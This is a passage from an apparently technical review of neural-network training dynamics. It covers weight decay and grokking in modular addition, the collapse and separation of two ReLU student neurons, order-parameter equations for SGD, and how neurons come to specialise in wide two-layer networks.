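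**Rapid cleanup** followed and lasted until about step 10,000. The weights kept growing because this still reduced the training loss, but weight decay removed the weaker frequencies in each neuron, and the test loss fell sharply.

**Slow cleanup** came last. The training loss was almost zero by then, so weight decay was the main force on the weights. They shrank, and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%. At the step size and weight decay in these runs, AdamW removes 0.02% of a weight per step, so a weight that receives no gradient takes about 3,500 steps to halve.

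In this account, weight decay helps select a frequency. In the idealised competition, only one frequency is left after enormous growth, but weight decay can remove the losing frequencies after growth has stopped.

Wang and colleagues show that weight decay also filters frequencies near the start. Let T be the time at which a frequency would diverge without weight decay. Decay at rate λ increasingly slows growth, so the frequency diverges only if T < 1/λ, at time −log(1 − λT)/λ. With λ = 0.001, a frequency with T = 500 diverges at 693 and one with T = 900 at 2,303, while one with T = 1,001 never diverges. A neuron shrinks to zero if none of its frequencies meets this condition. In their experiment with p = 113 and 2,000 neurons, most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew had highly concentrated frequencies.

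They trained these networks on 80% of the pairs and gave a tenth of the training pairs random labels. The results depended on λ:

| Weight decay λ | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | memorised | 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | learned | almost all memorised | almost 100% correct |
| 0.0005 | learned | ignored | good accuracy |
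| 0.001 | training failed | training failed | training failed |

The random labels were at first easier to fit than the correct ones, which helps to explain why memorisation comes early. Two training pairs reinforce each other if they have the same label and share x or y. Correctly labelled pairs that share x or y always have different labels, so only randomly labelled pairs can reinforce a correctly labelled one, while pairs of either kind can reinforce a randomly labelled one. When a tenth of the labels are random, a correctly labelled pair is reinforced by about a tenth as many pairs, on average, as a randomly labelled one.

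*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports a similar dependence on weight decay from 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. One run with weight decay of 0.00003 only memorised the training pairs. Another, with 0.00012, reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs after 8,300 updates, and a third, with 0.0012, learned the training pairs and then forgot them. These three runs also had different learning rates.

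The delay may also depend on weight decay in a simple way. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved this exactly for linear models trained with momentum. In these models, only weight decay acts on the weights in directions that don't affect predictions on the training data. When weight decay is weak, the delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where η is the step size, β the momentum and λ the weight decay, so halving λ doubles the delay. The delay Kim measured in modular addition followed the same rule. For nonlinear networks, however, the theory is only a local approximation.

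*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) disputes that weight decay is necessary. In its statistical model, generalisation can be delayed without it, and regularisation affects how long the delay lasts and whether the model reaches a given test accuracy at all. The two positions are compatible if weight decay is one of several possible causes of a delay. The evidence that weight decay matters for modular addition is strong, but Wang and colleagues' run without it, which never generalised, included random labels, so it doesn't show what would happen with clean data.

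### Other accounts of the same task

Earlier theories of modular addition mostly describe the network as a whole. He et al. compare their results with a 2024 paper by Yuandong Tian, which uses a modified squared loss. That loss splits into one part for each frequency, and each part depends on the neurons only through sums over all of them. Each term in a sum is the product of three Fourier coefficients of one neuron, two from its input weights and one from its output weights. A heuristic calculation for infinitely many neurons predicts that the sums whose three coefficients share a frequency approach 1 and the sums that mix frequencies approach 0.

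The mixed sums would vanish if every neuron had a single frequency, but they can also vanish when neurons mix frequencies. For example, a contribution of 0.5 from one neuron cancels a contribution of −0.5 from another. Predicting that the mixed sums vanish is therefore weaker than predicting that each neuron specialises. Peihao Wang and Zhangyang Wang made this approach rigorous in 2025 by treating training as a Wasserstein gradient flow with a symmetry constraint. Their result concerns the distribution of neurons. He and colleagues' theory instead describes competition inside one neuron at finite width, but relies on an idealised early phase to do so. Neither approach proves that every neuron in an ordinary finite network ends with one frequency.

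*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), by Xiaoman Ding and colleagues, also studies competition between frequencies, but across the whole network. In their experiments only a few frequencies survived, and those with a strong initial signal were more likely to survive. This agrees with the equations above, in which starting magnitude is important. In He and colleagues' wide network, however, all 11 frequencies survived, because each neuron kept only one but different neurons kept different ones.

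The main alternative explanation for delayed generalisation is a switch from lazy training to feature learning, in which the network first fits the training pairs with almost unchanged neurons and generalises only once the neurons have moved. Tian's 2025 theory has three stages: lazy learning, a stage in which neurons learn features independently, and one in which they interact. According to He and colleagues, these stages resemble their own three phases. The boundaries differ, because in their experiment the frequencies inside each neuron were already becoming more concentrated during memorisation, so that phase was not purely lazy. Kunin and colleagues' Alternating Gradient Flows instead divide the process into steps in which groups of neurons learn one frequency after another.

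## Two ReLU neurons: collapse, then separation

In modular addition, a neuron's starting weights largely determine which frequency it learns. Li and colleagues instead study a model with two ReLU teachers and two ReLU students on Gaussian inputs, where the strongest early signal is the same for both students. The teachers have unit weight vectors u₁ and u₂, separated by an angle α of at most 90°, and the students have weight vectors w₁ and w₂. All output weights are fixed at 1, and the students train by gradient flow on the population squared loss.

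The analysis uses two perpendicular directions in the teachers' plane. The bisector b points along u₁ + u₂, and the splitting direction s points along u₁ − u₂. A positive component along s brings a student closer to u₁. The numbers below are for perpendicular teachers unless another angle is given.

### Why both students turn to the bisector

For Gaussian inputs, the average product of two ReLU neurons with weight vectors w and u at an angle θ is |w||u|·J(θ), where

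J(θ) = ((π − θ)cos θ + sin θ) / (2π).

A student of length 1 at angles θ₁ and θ₂ to the teachers therefore has correlation J(θ₁) + J(θ₂) with the target. The correlation is 0.755 when the student points along the bisector, 0.659 when it points along either teacher, and 0.318 when it is perpendicular to both.

The Hermite expansion explains this order. In terms of the overlaps r₁ and r₂ with the teachers, the correlation is

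0.318 + 0.25·(r₁ + r₂) + 0.08·(r₁² + r₂²) + smaller terms of degree 4 and above.

The linear term is largest on the bisector, where r₁ + r₂ = 1.41, compared with 1 along a teacher. The quadratic term is the same in every direction in the plane, because r₁² + r₂² = 1. Only the small remaining terms are larger along the teachers than on the bisector.

The linear term dominates even more at a random start. In 10,000 dimensions, a student's direction has a component of about 0.01 along both the bisector b and the splitting direction s. The correlation then drives the student towards b with a strength of about 0.35 and along s with a strength of only 0.0016. The bisector has leap exponent 1 and the splitting direction has leap exponent 2. This difference depends on the teachers having equal output weights. If the weights were 1.2 and 0.8, the linear part of the target would also have a component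 along s.

Students can never separate in a theory that keeps only their correlation with the target and drops the interaction between them. Li and colleagues proved this for any number of students and for two or more teachers with the same angle, at most 90°, between every pair. For students of length 1, the total correlation is largest only when every student points along the average teacher direction. With ten perpendicular teachers, for example, a student's correlation is 2.46 if it points in the average direction and 1.93 if it points along a teacher. The total correlation is a sum of one term per student, so one student's position doesn't affect the best direction for another.

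Even a student that starts along a teacher's direction moves away from it at first. In *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, Tian (2017) simulated students that started with length 0.001, each exactly along its own teacher. Their components along the other teachers grew before they shrank.

Whether the students collapse depends on the activation. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (2024) studies teachers whose activation has no Hermite terms of degree 1 or 2. It proves that correlation alone sends each student to the nearest teacher when the teachers are perpendicular, so about k log k students find all k teachers with high probability. With the activation h₃ and two perpendicular teachers, for example, the correlation is r₁³ + r₂³, which is 1 on a teacher and 0.71 on the bisector. In the paper's simulations, the method still worked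 for nearly perpendicular teachers but failed when they overlapped too much. If the two h₃ teachers are 60° apart, the correlation is 1.30 on the bisector and 1.125 on a teacher, so the students collapse again.

### The stationary points

The full squared loss includes the interaction. In Li and colleagues' classification, its stationary points with both students nonzero are, up to swapping the students:

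| Position of the students | Lengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One on each teacher | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Both along b | any two that add up to 1.51 | 0.089 |
| Both along −b | any two that add up to 0.097 | 0.657 |
| One along b, one along −b | 1.51 and 0.097 | 0.086 |
| Mirror images across the teachers' plane, each 29° from b | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.074 |

The first row is the global minimum. The other points are saddles because the loss curves downwards in some direction at each one, so there are no poor local minima with both students nonzero. The last row requires at least three input dimensions.

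The proof first shows that, at a stationary point, the parts of w₁ and w₂ outside the teachers' plane must be parallel, which leaves at most three dimensions to consider. If either student lies outside the plane, both must have zero component along s, and solving an equation in one unknown then gives the mirror-image points. If both students lie in the plane, the proof considers the possible angles case by case.

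The new classification settles most of a question from Tian's paper. Li and colleagues attribute to Tian the conjecture that this loss has no poor local minima, but the conjecture printed in the paper is narrower. It is an inequality about the sign of a function of three angles, which Tian checked numerically on a fine grid. If true, it would rule out stationary points in the teachers' plane when the two students point in different directions and are either both between the teachers or both outside that sector. It would not cover the case of one inside and one outside. The new classification does not rely on the inequality and covers every position, but only for a limited range of teacher angles.

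Li and colleagues also proved that gradient flow converges to the teachers, in one order or the other, from almost every starting point, whatever its scale. The exceptions have probability zero under, for example, a Gaussian start. Because of the ReLU, the loss is not smooth where a student has length zero, so most of the work is in showing that students reach or approach zero length only from exceptional starts.

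This theorem covers both neurons, so it gives the strongest kind of conclusion about specialisation, but it gives no convergence rate. A path can start arbitrarily close to an exceptional one and spend arbitrarily long near a saddle, so estimating the training time requires following the path.

### Turning and growth

While the students are short, the teachers determine their motion. Apart from a factor of 1/(2π|w|), a student's direction changes according to the part of

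(π − θ₁)u₁ + (π − θ₂)u₂

that is perpendicular to the student. This part always turns the student towards b, unless the student points exactly along b or −b. Because of the factor 1/|w|, the turn takes a time proportional to the starting length. With a starting length of 0.01, the component along b grows by about 0.35 per unit of time and equals the original length after roughly 0.03 units.

Once both students lie along the bisector, with lengths R₁ and R₂, each length grows as

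dRᵢ/dt = 0.755 − (R₁ + R₂)/2.

The sum approaches 1.51 exponentially at rate 1, while the difference R₁ − R₂ stays constant. Students that reach the bisector with lengths 0.02 and 0.01 end this stage near 0.760 and 0.750. After three units of time, the average length is within about 5% of 0.755.

Li and colleagues proved that the path comes arbitrarily close to the saddle where both students equal 0.755b, within a time that depends only on α and the required closeness. The proof assumes that the starting weights are small enough, that their two lengths are within a constant factor of each other, and that neither student starts too close to −b. Gaussian starting weights of small enough scale meet these conditions except with a probability that falls exponentially in d.

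### Escape along the splitting direction

To see how the students separate, put both at Rb and move them apart slightly, to Rb + zs and Rb − zs. Three effects change z:

- The teachers increase it at a rate of 2 sin(α/2)/(πR) times z. Half of this comes from the student's turn towards the nearer teacher. The other half arises because the teachers lengthen the student along its current direction, which now tilts away from b.
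- The student's own quadratic term in the loss reduces it at rate ½.
- The interaction with the other student increases it at rate ½, because that student has moved the opposite way.

The last two effects cancel, and z grows. If both students had moved in the same direction, the interaction would also have reduced z. At the saddle, where R = 0.755, the teachers' contribution is 0.596, so a shared displacement shrinks at rate 0.404 and opposite displacements grow at rate 0.596.

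A single student would settle on the bisector at length 1.51. There the teachers contribute only 0.298, which the student's own quadratic term outweighs, so any displacement along s shrinks at rate 0.202. Separation therefore requires interaction between the two students.

For a displacement out of the teachers' plane, only the lengthening effect remains, because neither teacher becomes nearer than the other. The teachers' contribution is half as large, which gives the full set of rates at the saddle:

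| Direction of displacement | Students move together | Students move apart |
|---|---|---|
| Bisector | shrinks at 1 | stays constant |
| Splitting direction | shrinks at 0.404 | grows at 0.596 |
| Each out-of-plane direction | shrinks at 0.702 | grows at 0.298 |

Over ten units of time, a small in-plane split grows about 390-fold and an out-of-plane split grows about 20-fold. Physicists had long observed similar plateaus followed by specialisation in committee machines, which are two-layer networks with fixed output weights.

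### How long the escape takes

Let r₀ be the average starting length of the students and a₀ the difference between their starting components along s. The split already grows on the way to the saddle. Early in the growth stage R is about 0.755t, so the split grows at rate μ/t, where μ is the escape rate at the saddle (0.596). It is therefore proportional to t^μ. This begins when the turn ends, at a time of order r₀, and by time 1 the split has grown from a₀ to about a₀·r₀^(−μ). From then on it grows like exp(μt). Let T be the time at which the students' combined distance from the bisector line reaches some small fixed value. Li and colleagues proved that

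T = (1/μ)·log(r₀^μ / a₀) + a bounded error.

Making the initial split a million times smaller thus adds 23 units of time, which shows why a theorem that covers almost every initialization cannot give a uniform rate.

For independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, a₀ is typically of order σ and r₀ of order σ√d. The formula becomes

T = (1/μ − 1)·log(1/σ) + ½ log d + a bounded error.

With σ = 0.0001, the leading terms are 6.2 + 2.3 = 8.5 for d = 100 and 6.2 + 4.6 = 10.9 for d = 10,000. The error is bounded but has no explicit value, so these sums are a better guide to how the time changes with dimension than to the time itself. Dimension matters at fixed σ because the students start out longer in higher dimensions, so the split grows less before the saddle.

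The timed theorem has stricter conditions than the convergence theorem. The starting lengths must be balanced, and a₀ must be at least of order r₀/√d. Both students must start with positive components along b, and their components along s must have opposite signs. Gaussian weights meet the sign conditions with probability 1/8. All the conditions together still hold with constant probability, but the theorem does not describe a typical start.

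The theorem also requires σd·(1 + log(1/σ) + log d) to be below an unspecified constant smaller than 1. For σ = 0.0001, this quantity is 0.15 at d = 100 and 19 at d = 10,000, so the theorem does not cover d = 10,000 and the 10.9 figure is an extrapolation. The condition is needed because the out-of-plane part of the weights starts about √d times larger than the splitting component, a factor of 100 at d = 10,000. Growth is faster in the plane, but it needs time to make up the difference.

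Li and colleagues ran experiments with random starts at σ = 0.0001 and measured the time to reach a distance of 0.1 from the bisector line, averaging over five runs for each setting. This time grew roughly in proportion to log d, with fitted slopes of 0.48 and 0.55, close to the predicted ½. The additional time to come within 0.05 of the global minimum hardly changed with dimension. They did not select starts with favourable signs, which suggests that the sign conditions are a limitation of the proof. The theorem gives no value for the constant to compare with the measurements.

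### Staying away from the out-of-plane saddles

After leaving the bisector, the students could in principle approach the mirror-image saddles outside the teachers' plane. A comparison between coordinates excludes this for many starts. Let zᵢ be student i's component along s and yᵢ its component along some out-of-plane direction. Their equations for the first student are

2π·dz₁/dt = (θ₂ − θ₁)sin(α/2) + A₁z₁ − (π − γ)z₂
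2π·dy₁/dt = A₁y₁ − (π − γ)y₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the student's angles to the teachers, γ is the angle between the students, and the same factor A₁ appears in both lines. The second student's equations have the same form. The only difference between the two lines is the first term, which comes from the teachers and has the same sign as z₁.

Suppose z₁ starts positive and z₂ negative. If z₁ were the first to reach zero, the first two terms of its equation would vanish, leaving −(π − γ)z₂, which is positive. Then z₁ would be increasing at that moment, which is impossible if it has just fallen to zero. The same argument applies to z₂, so the signs never change.

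Suppose that |yᵢ| ≤ C|zᵢ| at the start, for both students and every out-of-plane direction. Then the four gaps C|zᵢ| − yᵢ and C|zᵢ| + yᵢ all begin nonnegative. If one gap reaches zero while the others are nonnegative, its derivative is positive, because the teacher term contributes a positive amount and the interaction adds a nonnegative multiple of one of the other student's gaps. So no gap can become negative. This is again the comparison principle for cooperative systems, with a strictly positive extra term.

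Because z₁ and z₂ have opposite signs, |y₁ − y₂| ≤ C|z₁ − z₂| at all times. At a mirror-image saddle, z₁ = z₂ = 0 but the students are 0.82 apart outside the plane, so the bound keeps the path a minimum distance from the saddle. For d = 100 and C = 4, the proof gives a distance of about 0.014. Gaussian initial weights have opposite signs along s with probability ½. When they do, a finite C always exists, but its value depends on the initialization.

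The argument also identifies which student learns which teacher. If the students' components along s start with opposite signs, the student with the positive component ends at u₁ and the other at u₂. If they start with the same sign, the growth rates at the saddle suggest that the student with the larger component goes to u₁, because the shared part of the components shrinks while their difference grows.

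### More neurons, obtuse angles and finite data

The collapse result also holds for more than two neurons, but there is no comparable theory of the separation. Tian proved separation in a special case with K perpendicular teachers and K students. Each student starts with a component x along its own teacher and a smaller component y along each of the others, a symmetry that a random start does not have. The students reach their teachers whenever x > y, however small the difference, whereas x = y leads to a saddle.

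The classification of stationary points cannot carry over unchanged to larger networks, because they have poor local minima. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) showed this for 6 to 20 neurons. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) describe families of such minima in which some student neurons point away from the teacher neurons.

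For two neurons, the classification of stationary points and the result that correlation alone leads to the bisector both hold for teacher angles up to about 127.5°. Above that angle, the bisector is no longer even a local maximum of the correlation, and new stationary points appear at which both students share another direction. With teachers 150° apart, such a direction lies 67° from the bisector and 8° from one of the teachers. Li and colleagues did not classify all the stationary points in this range, and their theorems about the path and its timing extend only to 90°.

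Bounding the escape time with high probability from a random start is still an open problem, even for teachers at most 90° apart. The analysis also assumes the population loss, infinitesimal steps and fixed output weights. With a finite training set, small neurons align with the extremal vectors of the data, which need not lie on the bisector, and the exact symmetry between the two teachers is lost. It is unknown how many examples would be enough to preserve the sequence of collapse and separation.

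## Order parameters: specialisation in high input dimension

Long before the analysis of two ReLU neurons, statistical physicists had found a way to track online SGD with finite step sizes in networks with any small number of neurons. David Saad and Sara Solla gave the method its standard form in 1995. It describes the network by a few inner products between weight vectors, called order parameters, instead of by the individual weights, and becomes exact as the input dimension goes to infinity.

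### From weights to inner products

Let the student compute f(x) = σ(w₁·x) + … + σ(wₘ·x), with all output weights fixed at 1. The teacher has the same form, with K neurons and unit weight vectors u₁, …, u_K. The order parameters are

Rᵢₚ = wᵢ·uₚ and Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ.

For Gaussian inputs, wᵢ·x and uₚ·x are jointly Gaussian with covariances given by R, Q and the teacher's own inner products, so these covariances determine the population loss. With two student neurons, two teacher neurons and 10,000 inputs, seven order parameters (four in R and three in Q) replace 20,000 weights.

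Write e = f(x) − y for the error on one example. With step size η/d, an SGD step adds −(η/d)·e·σ′(wᵢ·x)·x to wᵢ, so each order parameter changes by an amount of order 1/d, partly at random. Over d steps the average changes add up to order 1, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave only about 1/√d. If t counts examples in units of d, then as d goes to infinity the order parameters obey

dRᵢₚ/dt = −η E[e σ′(wᵢ·x)(uₚ·x)]
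dQᵢⱼ/dt = −η E[e σ′(wᵢ·x)(wⱼ·x) + e σ′(wⱼ·x)(wᵢ·x)] + η² E[e² σ′(wᵢ·x)σ′(wⱼ·x)].

The expectations depend only on R and Q, so the equations form a closed system.

The η² term, which gradient flow lacks, appears here because |x|² is about d, so the squared length of a step matters as much as its average direction. If the labels are noisy, this term keeps the loss above zero. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* that, for small η, a student as wide as its teacher with activation erf(z/√2) has a final loss of ηs²m/(2√3π), where s² is the variance of the label noise. With m = 4, η = 0.2 and s = 0.1, this is 0.0007.

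### The plateau

The equations have the same form for every student neuron, so neurons that start with identical order parameters keep them identical. The system therefore has a symmetric fixed point, where every student neuron has the same overlap with every teacher neuron. Saad and Solla traced the long plateau in the loss to this point. The fixed point is unstable, so small differences between the student neurons grow exponentially until each one aligns with one teacher neuron.

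For two perpendicular teacher neurons, the erf activation and small η, both student neurons lie along the bisector at the fixed point, with length 0.577. The loss there is 0.012, compared with 0.333 for a network that outputs zero. A difference between the student neurons along u₁ − u₂ grows exponentially at rate 0.066η. With 10,000 inputs, a random start gives a difference of about 0.01, which takes roughly log(100)/(0.066η) = 70/η units of time to reach order 1. For η = 0.1 that is 700 units, or 7 million examples. With a million inputs and the same η, the starting difference is about 0.001 and the plateau lasts about 1,050 units. The plateau's length in units of t therefore grows like log d, as it does for two ReLU neurons.

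Goldt and colleagues observed both stages in a network with 784 inputs and a teacher of four neurons. On the plateau, each of the student's four neurons overlapped about equally with all the teacher neurons, and later each was strongly correlated with only one. According to *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), a student wider than its teacher stays on a plateau at the same loss, for a time proportional to the student's width. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) also finds a symmetric plateau that ends in a continuous transition, using an equilibrium calculation that does not follow training step by step.

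On the plateau, an erf network computes a nearly linear function. Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* that the neurons have moved a long way and all compute much the same function, so this is not lazy training, though it can look like it. They also note that if the starting overlaps with the teacher are exactly zero, the equations never leave the unspecialised state.

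### Theorems behind the equations

Goldt and colleagues proved that, up to any fixed time T, the order parameters of SGD differ from the solution of the equations by at most C(T)/√d on average. They assume Gaussian inputs and label noise, an activation that is bounded along with its first two derivatives, and a width and step size that stay fixed as d grows. Veiga and colleagues repaired gaps in the proof and extended the theorem to widths that grow with d. Their error bound is of order exp(CT)·log(m)·√δ, where δ is the time one example takes, which is 1/d in this setting.

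ReLU networks remain a difficulty because the theorem of Veiga and colleagues requires the right-hand sides of the equations to change at a bounded rate as the order parameters change. For ReLU neurons, this condition fails when two weight vectors become parallel, as they do when a student neuron aligns with a teacher neuron.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, proved a more general theorem for any finite set of statistics of the weights whose average changes depend, in the limit, only on the statistics themselves, provided the gradient noise is not too large. For each problem, at most one scaling of the step size with d can produce extra terms such as the η² term. With smaller steps, the statistics follow gradient flow. Near a fixed point, the average motion vanishes, and the remaining fluctuations, suitably magnified, obey a stochastic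 differential equation.

A deterministic limit can still have a random outcome, because the starting point is random. In one example, a two-layer network is trained on a version of the XOR problem with Gaussian clusters, and 22 statistics describe the training. From a random start, the network first converges to a poor classifier with probability 29/32. The chance of success approaches 1 as the width grows.

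### Step size, width and the order of limits

Veiga and colleagues put the mean-field factor 1/m in front of the network. If γ is the step size in this scaling, then γ/m plays the part of η, and one unit of time takes dm/γ examples. Four cases are possible:

| γ/m as d grows | Terms left in the equations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to zero | Gradient flow only | Label noise leaves no residual loss |
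| Stays constant | Gradient flow and noise | The loss levels off at a value set by the label noise |
| Grows, but more slowly than √d | Noise only | Inner products with the teacher stay at their starting values |
| Grows faster than √d | No guaranteed equations | Outside the theory |

Simulations of the first case used eight student neurons, four teacher neurons and γ proportional to 1/√d. The residual loss fell as a power of d with exponents between −0.46 and −0.50, close to the predicted −0.5. The starting order parameters did not depend on d, so the simulations test the effect of noise but not how long a randomly initialised network takes to escape the plateau.

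Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*, used the same equations to reach the mean-field limit. The input dimension does not appear in the gradient-flow version, so two networks with the same initial order parameters evolve identically whether they have 5 inputs or 5,000. The number of equations does grow with the square of the width, because Q has an entry for every pair of student neurons. To reduce it, they split each student weight vector into its projection onto the span of the teacher and a remainder. Because the initialisation is rotationally symmetric, they could replace the remainder by its length and an independent random direction. With K teacher neurons, this leaves K + 1 numbers per student neuron. For 1,000 student neurons and two teacher neurons, the number of equations falls from 502,500 to 3,000. As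 the number of student neurons m grows, the distribution of these numbers follows a mean-field equation.

They proved that, for a smooth and bounded activation, the loss in this description differs from the loss in the full equations by at most exp(CT)·(1/√m + 1/√d) up to time T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem covers only the loss, but in a simulation with ten student neurons and two teacher neurons, the paths of individual neurons also stayed close to those given by the equations. All ten student neurons first pointed midway between the two teacher neurons, then split evenly between them.

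Over a fixed time, the two limits agree if γ/m goes to zero, but they give different results for random initialisation. If d goes to infinity first, all initial overlaps with the teacher become zero and the network never specialises. If m goes to infinity first, the initial overlaps keep a spread of 1/√d, and some neurons start with much larger overlaps than this. In a real network, d and m are both finite, and specialisation takes a time of at least order log d. At T = log d, the factor exp(CT) in the bound equals d^C, so the bound shrinks with d only if C is below ½. Veiga and colleagues left open the general question of how long two-layer networks take to specialise from random initialisation.

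### One teacher neuron, then many

For one student neuron and one teacher neuron with information exponent k above 2, gradient flow takes a time of order d^((k − 2)/2). The number of examples also depends on the step size. If an SGD step of size η adds −η times the gradient to a unit weight vector, the signal raises the overlap r by about η·rᵏ⁻¹. The random part of the step has squared length of about η²d, so rescaling the vector to length 1 lowers the overlap by about η²d·r. At r = 1/√d, the gain exceeds the loss only if η is below about d^(−k/2). Dividing the flow time by this step size gives dᵏ⁻¹ examples, the count that Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved in 2020. For k = 4 and d = 100, that is 100/0.0001 = 1 million examples.

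With many teacher neurons, each one has its own search time. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, studied perpendicular teacher neurons with positive output weights aₚ and an even activation with k above 2. The student trains both layers at once from a tiny start, and the size of each neuron's output is tied to the length of its weight vector. A student neuron with starting overlap r reaches teacher neuron p after a time proportional to

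1/(aₚ·rᵏ⁻²).

The pair with the shortest time finishes first. Both neurons then drop out of the competition, and the pair with the shortest time among the rest comes next. Suppose that k = 4, the teacher's output weights are 0.8 and 0.6, and the starting overlaps are:

| | Teacher neuron 1 | Teacher neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student neuron A | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Student neuron B | 0.025 | 0.010 |

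Neuron A learns teacher neuron 1 first. Neuron B was also growing fastest towards teacher neuron 1, but once A has learned it, teacher neuron 1 no longer contributes to the remaining error. B therefore learns teacher neuron 2, which takes 12 times as long as A took to learn teacher neuron 1.

Ren and colleagues proved that about P·log P student neurons are enough to find the P strongest teacher neurons with high probability. The overlap with each of these teacher neurons rises from close to zero to almost 1 in a short interval around the predicted time. P student neurons specialise, each to a different teacher neuron, and all the others stay negligibly small. The theorem also predicts from the starting weights which student neuron learns each teacher neuron, something no mean-field result can do.

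This result requires a very large input dimension d. One of the conditions on d contains the eighth power of a quantity that is at least mP·max(m, P). With constants set to 1, ten teacher neurons already require d to be above 10²⁴. The number of examples is dᵏ⁻¹ times a power of P.

Many abrupt transitions can add up to a smooth loss curve. If aₚ is proportional to p^(−β) with β above ½, teacher neuron p takes about p^β times as long as the first, and the loss falls as a power of time with exponent −(2β − 1)/β. For β = 1, leaving out logarithmic factors and differences in starting overlap:

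| Time, relative to the first teacher neuron | Teacher neurons learned | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.6% |

The curve levels off when the student runs out of neurons, at a loss of order m^(1 − 2β), again up to logarithms. Ren and colleagues propose this as a model of the scaling laws of large networks. Their proof requires k above 2 to keep the teacher neurons' transitions separate. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) studies SGD dynamics and scaling laws for quadratic activations, where k = 2. All these counts are for small steps on fresh examples. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) finds different counts for a few very large steps.

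### Width proportional to input dimension

Zhou and colleagues let the number of teacher neurons grow in proportion to d, whereas the proof by Ren and colleagues allows it to grow only as a small power of d. Their teacher and student both have m neurons with random Gaussian starting weights, fixed output weights and an output factor of 1/√m. The theory of Zhou and colleagues is a physics calculation checked by simulation, and several of its steps are assumptions.

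With m = d = 560 there are 313,600 overlaps rᵢₚ between student and teacher neurons. Instead of following each one, Zhou and colleagues track the moments of their distribution,

Bₖ = (1/m)·Σᵢₚ rᵢₚᵏ,

together with the corresponding moments Aₖ for pairs of teacher neurons and Cₖ for pairs of student neurons. For weight vectors of equal length, the Hermite formula for two neurons gives

E[(f(x) − y)²] = Σₖ cₖ²(Aₖ − 2Bₖ + Cₖ).

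Random fluctuations in the moments are assumed to become negligible as m and d grow, but earlier theorems establish this only for networks with few neurons.

**Collective learning.** The student first learns the linear part of the teacher, in about d/η steps. This requires only that the student's weight vectors have the same sum as the teacher's. Learning the quadratic part takes about d²/η steps and determines the student's weights only up to a rotation that mixes the neurons, so individual overlaps can stay near 1/√d. For a ReLU network, the formula above gives a loss of 0.68 at the start and 0.0225 after these two stages, so the loss falls by 97% before any neuron specialises.

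The equations for the linear part follow from comparing the sizes of the terms. Those for the quadratic part also assume Gaussian closure, which treats the overlaps as jointly Gaussian. The overlaps are jointly Gaussian at a random start, and histograms from the simulations suggest that this remains a good approximation until neurons begin to specialise. With 400 neurons and 100 inputs, the predicted loss closely matched the simulated loss up to the plateau for ReLU, tanh and ELU (a smooth variant of ReLU). The tanh network skips the quadratic stage because its activation has no quadratic part.

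**The onset of specialisation.** Let q be the lowest degree above 2 in the activation's Hermite expansion, which is 3 for tanh and ELU and 4 for ReLU. On the plateau, an overlap r grows in each step by about

(2qηc_q²/(md))·r^(q − 1).

This is the growth law for a single neuron with an extra factor of 1/m, because each neuron contributes only a small part of the output. A student neuron has m teacher neurons to choose from, so its largest starting overlap is about √(log m/m) instead of 1/√m. From there, growth to order 1 takes about

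m^(1 + q/2) / (η·(log m)^((q − 2)/2))

steps. As with a single neuron, noise limits the step size, here to about (log m/m)^((q − 2)/2). Substituting this value gives the number of examples needed:

m^q / (log m)^(q − 2).

Ignoring constants, this is 28 million for q = 3 and 2.5 billion for q = 4 when m = d = 560. A single neuron with information exponent q needs d^(q − 1) examples up to logarithms, so recovering one feature among m takes about m times as many.

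Interaction with other neurons could cancel this growth. Zhou and colleagues assume that, on average over the plateau, growth stays within constant factors of the formula, and they checked this numerically. They also assume that enough of the growing overlaps belong to different teacher neurons. The conclusion that a positive fraction of neurons specialises at this time is therefore well supported but not proven.

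In simulations with q from 3 to 6 and m = d up to 560, the onset times closely followed the formula for a fixed step size, here η = 0.1. This is good evidence for the growth law, but it does not directly test the final formula, in which the step size shrinks as the network grows. It is also unclear why the agreement holds, since a fixed step size should eventually let noise overwhelm the signal.

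**Quadratic shielding.** Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak effect of noise to what the network has already learned. On the plateau, the remaining error is proportional to c_q. A neuron's gradient on one example multiplies this error by σ′, which still contains the linear and quadratic parts of the activation, so the noise in a single step has variance proportional to c_q². But most of this noise disturbs the linear and quadratic parts of the network's output, which training corrects within about d²/η steps, long before specialisation. The movement that accumulates leaves both parts unchanged, and its variance is proportional only to c_q⁴.

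This raises the permitted step size, and shortens the time to specialise, by a factor of order E[σ′(z)²]/c_q², or about 75 for ReLU. The power of m stays the same. The calculation assumes that training keeps the weights exactly on the set where the linear and quadratic parts match the teacher's, but SGD keeps them there only approximately.

To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues trained 16 copies of a network with 100 neurons and 100 inputs from the same point on the plateau, each on different examples, and measured how quickly their overlaps drifted apart. The rate was proportional to c_q² over short intervals and to c_q⁴ over long ones, as predicted. The change occurred at about 25,000 steps, which is how long training takes to restore the quadratic part in these networks.

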